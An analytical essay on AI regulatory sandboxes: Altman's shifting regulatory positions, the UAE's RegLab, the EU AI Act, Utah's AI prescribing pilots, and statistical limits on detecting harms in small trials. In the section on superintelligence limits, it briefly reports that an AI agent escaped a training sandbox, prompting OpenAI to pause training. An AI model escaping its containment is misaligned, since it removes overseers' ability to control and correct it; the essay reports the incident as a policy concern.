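No OpenAI product or language model appears on the government's list of RegLab licences. This does not rule out a test elsewhere, since the UAE has separate sandboxes for telecommunications, insurance and financial technology. One of these, in an Abu Dhabi financial free zone, is also called RegLab. OpenAI could have applied for a licence, as the American company UPS did for its aircraft. But a temporary licence mainly helps firms that cannot operate without one, so a company that can already sell its chatbot has little reason to apply.

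As for the conference, neither Al Olama's interview nor the RegLab documents settle whether the UAE ever held it.

Several of the government's AI initiatives in 2026 were about using the technology rather than regulating it. In the middle of the year the UAE created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) described as a way to streamline public services. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, spoke of a "more efficient, agile, and proactive" model of government (Zawya, *UAE to set up new data, artificial intelligence authority*). In September he introduced an AI adviser intended to make the Cabinet's decisions faster and more accurate (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). On 25 November the Cabinet approved Mira, an AI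 agent that will help people use government services (Gulf News, 2026, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*), and a federal AI platform named FedAI (The National, 2026, *UAE Cabinet approves children's charter setting out 10 cultural rights*).

In one respect this is closer to what Altman wanted than any RegLab licence, because he had praised governments that "lean in" and the UAE is doing so on a large scale. But in his sandbox, regulators would also learn from the experiment and write rules based on it. The new authority's remit includes data governance, so it may produce rules that bind AI companies, but the government announced these projects mainly as improvements in speed and efficiency.

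### Altman before the Senate

Altman's emphasis had shifted by 8 May 2025, when he appeared before the US Senate's commerce committee. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he called for more chips, energy and supercomputers to meet demand. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he wrote. He promoted OpenAI for Countries, a scheme in which OpenAI would help governments build data centres and they would invest in OpenAI's data centres in the US in return. He mentioned "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm" as part of what OpenAI wanted to build, but he did not ask for a regulator, a licence, an international agency or a sandbox. He also wanted AI "built on democratic values" to prevail over an authoritarian version. That same month OpenAI became a partner in Stargate UAE, in a country the AP had called an autocratic federation.

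Altman went further when he answered questions. He called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, who described his position as a notable shift from two years earlier. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the US needed NIST, its standards agency, to set standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman answered. The other three witnesses, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, all said yes. Cantwell's proposal was modest. In her own record of the exchange, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the question is whether NIST should support the development of standards, which she compared to those for electricity.

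Altman did not reject all regulation. "Of course there need to be some guardrails," he told the senators, and he later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". His answers are also technically compatible with the IAEA model, because that proposal exempted weaker systems and the models on sale in 2025 were not superintelligent. But he left out of his prepared statement in Washington an argument he had made unprompted in Dubai, that the most powerful systems should be audited before release. The chairman of the Washington committee, Ted Cruz, attacked European-style rules in his opening speech.

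Cruz also announced a bill for an American "regulatory sandbox" that would "remove barriers to AI adoption". Altman said that he was "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks, but then talked about growing up with the early internet rather than about the sandbox. Cruz wanted a sandbox to keep rules from slowing AI adoption, whereas Altman had described one in Dubai as a way to find out which rules to write.

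### The IAEA model returns

On 19 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Altman said the world "urgently" needed regulation or safeguards for AI. The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* quotes him as adding that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI". Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports nearly the same words.

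Altman had first made the comparison three years earlier, but he now described the body's work differently. The agency he proposed in 2023 could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. In New Delhi he emphasised coordination and the ability to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", which a body with much weaker powers could do. As in Dubai, he was calling for global oversight in a country where he was doing business. On the same day, OpenAI announced a data-centre plan with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company.

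In April OpenAI published a policy paper that included auditing and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune that it was a "real improvement" on the company's earlier, vaguer documents (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026). He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been a major donor to it. Calvin's objection applies to all of Altman's statements about regulation, because such statements are easy to make and the lobbying that OpenAI's leaders fund may be better evidence of the laws they want.

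By September Altman was asking governments for more specific measures. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on the 21st, proposed complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting. Two days later, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). He wanted standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify one another's compliance.

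The UAE no longer had the leading part that Altman had suggested for it in Dubai. One heading in OpenAI's paper was "The United States should lead". At the UN, Altman said that the most important decisions must be shaped by "governments accountable to the people that they serve", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). That description does not fit the UAE well, though six weeks later in Abu Dhabi he called the UAE the most forward-looking country in the world on AI. The US government was not offering to lead either. The day before Altman spoke at the UN, President Trump had told it that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate the technology.

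### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control of the future as both "the reason to keep building AI" and the reason for limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show adequate safeguards, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

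The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n successive words of a text, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Companies could use this score to tell when a model has reached a threshold, but they would need a separate test for whether anyone can still monitor the model.

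The proposal keeps two features of the 2023 plan: it would apply only to the most capable systems, and companies would have to satisfy safety requirements before going further. Altman's attitude to stopping has changed more. In 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote, in the statement that OpenAI published, that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. In 2026 he and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". The two positions can be reconciled, since a company can refuse to build something that it expects others to build anyway. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. (Here the word has its computing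 sense, an isolated environment for running software.)

They argued that shared rules were necessary to keep cautious companies from falling behind, which makes enforcement essential. The 2023 statement proposed that an international agency oversee AI and warned that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime". As Constantin noted, the 2026 proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

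## What AI sandboxes elsewhere show about the idea

Altman argued for a sandbox on the grounds that governments write better rules after a contained trial. Britain, the European Union and the US state of Utah have set up sandboxes that bear on this claim, but the evidence from them is mostly about whether sandboxes help companies, and very little is about whether they produce better laws. The AI trials so far have also been much too small and short to detect the kind of harm that Altman said kept him up at night.

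### What the British sandbox achieved

The FCA's sandbox was the first in the world and has had more participating companies than any other, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). The most useful measurement of its effects is in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues later published the study in a journal (2024). They compared how much capital British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and 2019 if they joined the sandbox with how much a large group of similar firms raised without joining. Because firms joined at different times, the economists could separate the effect of joining from that of a good year for the whole industry.

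Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They also became more likely to survive and to obtain patents. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that firms that completed successful tests received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. Much of that gap is probably due to selection, since a firm good enough to get in and pass its test would have attracted investors anyway.

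The reasons for the increase matter more for Altman's idea than its size. Small and young firms gained the most, and firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. After firms entered the sandbox, a larger share of their funding came from first-time investors and from abroad. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm and made regulation cheaper to deal with. So the sandbox helped firms learn about existing rules from the regulator's staff, whereas Altman wanted a trial from which the regulator would learn.

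More funding is therefore not evidence of better rules, because investors might be just as keen on a firm if the regulator had simply been lenient with it. Hellmann and colleagues did find benefits to others besides the participants, but they too were studying the effect on an industry. To test Altman's claim, someone would have to compare rules that regulators wrote after trials with rules they wrote without trials, and see which needed less correction later. That would be difficult, because regulators choose which products to try out and probably choose the easier ones.

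### Europe wrote the rules first

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the rules first and then uses sandboxes to help companies meet them, which is the reverse of Altman's order. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, though several states may share one. A company agrees a plan with the authority and tests its system for a limited time before selling it. It receives guidance and an exit report, which must count in its favour when it later has to show that it complies with the Act. If it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people.

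Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up AI sandboxes. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed that year, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. When negotiators provisionally agreed the change in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The total may depend on what qualifies, since the website artificialintelligenceact.eu describes Denmark's sandbox as operational, while Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain's was running. On the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the first rules for high-risk AI systems take effect only four months after the new deadline, so companies in the slower countries will have little time to practise in a sandbox first.

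Spain offers the best European evidence of a regulator learning from a sandbox. Its sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems, and by December the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The trial may well have improved the guidelines, but they explain an existing law, so Spain has not shown that a trial improves the law itself.

The Act provides a way for lessons to reach lawmakers, since national authorities must report every year on incidents and lessons learnt and can recommend changes to the Act. But exit reports become public only if the company and the authority both agree. Other regulators would probably learn most from trials that went badly, and companies have the least reason to publicise those.

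Marcelin also warns that companies might choose the least strict national sandbox. EU members share one AI law, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that they agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds on 4 December 2026. A country that wanted to be the whole world's sandbox would have no such partners. It would be competing for foreign companies and could attract them by letting them do more.

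### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah's programme is closer to what Altman described. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can make an agreement with the relevant regulator to relax a state rule for one company. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main reason for these agreements is "to gather evidence" on whether a rule needs updating and how. The office can recommend legislation in its annual report to state lawmakers. It lists five AI and technology laws that it has supported, on subjects such as mental health chatbots and deepfakes, but does not say that any of them resulted from such an agreement.

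In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. The patient gives informed consent, answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The system can choose only from approved creams and gels. It must turn away or refer some patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

Human supervision decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve each prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, the state and the company both say physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, though ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued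 Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the check is weekly. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

### What 500 clean cases would prove

Suppose the system causes serious harm in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n cases without harm, the physicians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

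| Cases without harm | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Five hundred patients may be enough for acne cream, since the state has excluded the most dangerous drugs and the patients most at risk, but they would be too few for a general-purpose product with 100 million users. A harm that struck one user in 10,000 would injure 10,000 people, and a 500-person trial would have a 95% chance of missing it. In Nolla's last stage, physicians review a 10% sample of prescriptions. From that sample alone, they would need about 300,000 prescriptions to have the same chance of catching such a harm as they would from reviewing every one of 30,000. They also review every reported side effect, so they should learn much sooner of any harm that patients notice.

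The assumption that errors are independent is also generous. A model may repeat the same mistake with every patient of a certain type, and 500 similar patients might not include that type at all. Utah has already changed one agreement in a way that reduces this problem. Another company, Doctronic, runs a pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. The system could originally qualify for less supervision after 250 renewals in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines. If only 50 of the original 250 had involved heart drugs, for example, a record with no errors would have ruled out only error rates above about 6% for those drugs.

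### Harms that nobody can count

These calculations work only if somebody can recognise a failure when it happens. That may not be possible with the unintended societal misalignments that Altman feared. If children who do their schoolwork with AI gradually became slightly worse at reasoning for themselves, a doctor or teacher could not identify any one child as a case. Researchers would have to compare large groups of children who used AI with groups who did not.

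Detecting a small change in risk requires very large groups. If 1% of people suffer some misfortune each year without AI, and AI raises that to 1.1%, a conventional trial would need about 160,000 people with AI and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a country of ten million, the same difference would mean 10,000 more victims a year.

Sandboxes are also limited in what they can show because they are short. A Utah agreement lasts up to a year and can be extended twice, by a year each time, and FCA tests are usually shorter. A child who started school with an AI tutor would finish more than a decade later, and companies would have replaced the model many times by then.

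Some effects of AI would not appear in a trial of one company's product, even if it ran for decades. A job applicant who uses AI to write a better cover letter gains an advantage. When every applicant does it, employers can no longer learn anything from the letters and may rely on personal connections instead. A pilot with 500 applicants would miss this effect and record only that all 500 were satisfied.

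### The case for a national trial

Altman's loose description of "people" experimenting with "the future" has some merit here, because a national trial could reveal effects that small trials of single firms are bound to miss. The UAE has roughly ten million residents, enough to reveal rare harms and small changes in averages. Schools, employers and courts could all adapt to AI at once, and researchers could see how the products of several companies interacted. The government could compare school results, medical records and employment figures from before and after. Even a rough early warning would be valuable to countries that had not yet adopted AI as widely.

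A national government can also relax more of the law than a state can. Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The UAE's Cabinet can suspend federal law for a RegLab trial.

But ten million people who all adopt AI together are, for some purposes, a sample of one. If unemployment rose, researchers would struggle to tell whether AI or the price of oil had caused it. The government could introduce AI in some emirates before others and compare them, much as Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that joined the British sandbox at different times. This would be a weak experiment, because there are only seven emirates, they vary greatly in size, and many people live in one and work in another. It would still be much better than giving AI to everyone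 at once and looking for changes afterwards.

### Containing software in one country

Altman wanted the trial to happen in "some contained way". Utah can contain Nolla's system fairly well because each patient must prove their identity and each prescription goes through a pharmacy under a named physician's licence. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify regulators within 24 hours and return to full human review.

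A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of the pharmacy. People can send the text, code and images it produces anywhere in the world, and stopping the trial would not undo a change in how schools teach or companies hire. Timing is an even bigger problem. If a company releases a product in the UAE and everywhere else in the same month, the UAE's experience comes too late to protect people elsewhere. The trial would be far more useful if the company kept the product off other markets until the results were in, but it would lose a lot of revenue, and Altman did not ask companies to wait in his sandbox answer.

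### Whether the results would carry over

Most people in the UAE are foreign citizens, and their right to stay often depends on a job. This makes AI's effects on employment especially hard to interpret. A clerk in France who loses a job to AI appears in the French unemployment figures, but a foreign clerk in Dubai might have to go home and would then disappear from the Emirati figures. The trial could therefore make AI look less harmful than it would be elsewhere. The UAE also has no party elections, so the trial could not show how AI affects them.

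Other findings would probably apply better elsewhere. Whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes or follow bad medical advice may not depend much on citizenship, and the UAE's mix of nationalities could even help show how a model performs in many languages.

### Reporting harm

All these trials depend on people reporting harms. If users report only a fraction r of the harms they suffer, the upper bound on the harm rate after n cases with no reported harm rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). If they reported one harm in ten, 500 such cases would rule out only rates above about 6%, the same as 50 cases in which every harm was sure to be reported.

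Utah's experience with Doctronic shows that outside criticism can influence how a sandbox is run. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. Its head said that he and his colleagues had found out from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an AP story, and 11 members called for a halt to the programme. The state did not halt it, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now consults a working group from the board on new proposals. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

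A similar public dispute seems unlikely in the UAE, where the AP describes speech as tightly controlled. People would probably report a rash from an acne cream, but they might be less willing to report that a government-promoted AI system was spying on them or misleading them, especially if they were foreigners who could lose their right to stay. Emirati state funds also own part of OpenAI, so a complaint about one of its products would go to a government that profits from it. A foreign university or another independent body could collect complaints anonymously, and RegLab might be able to require this because it can attach conditions to a licence.
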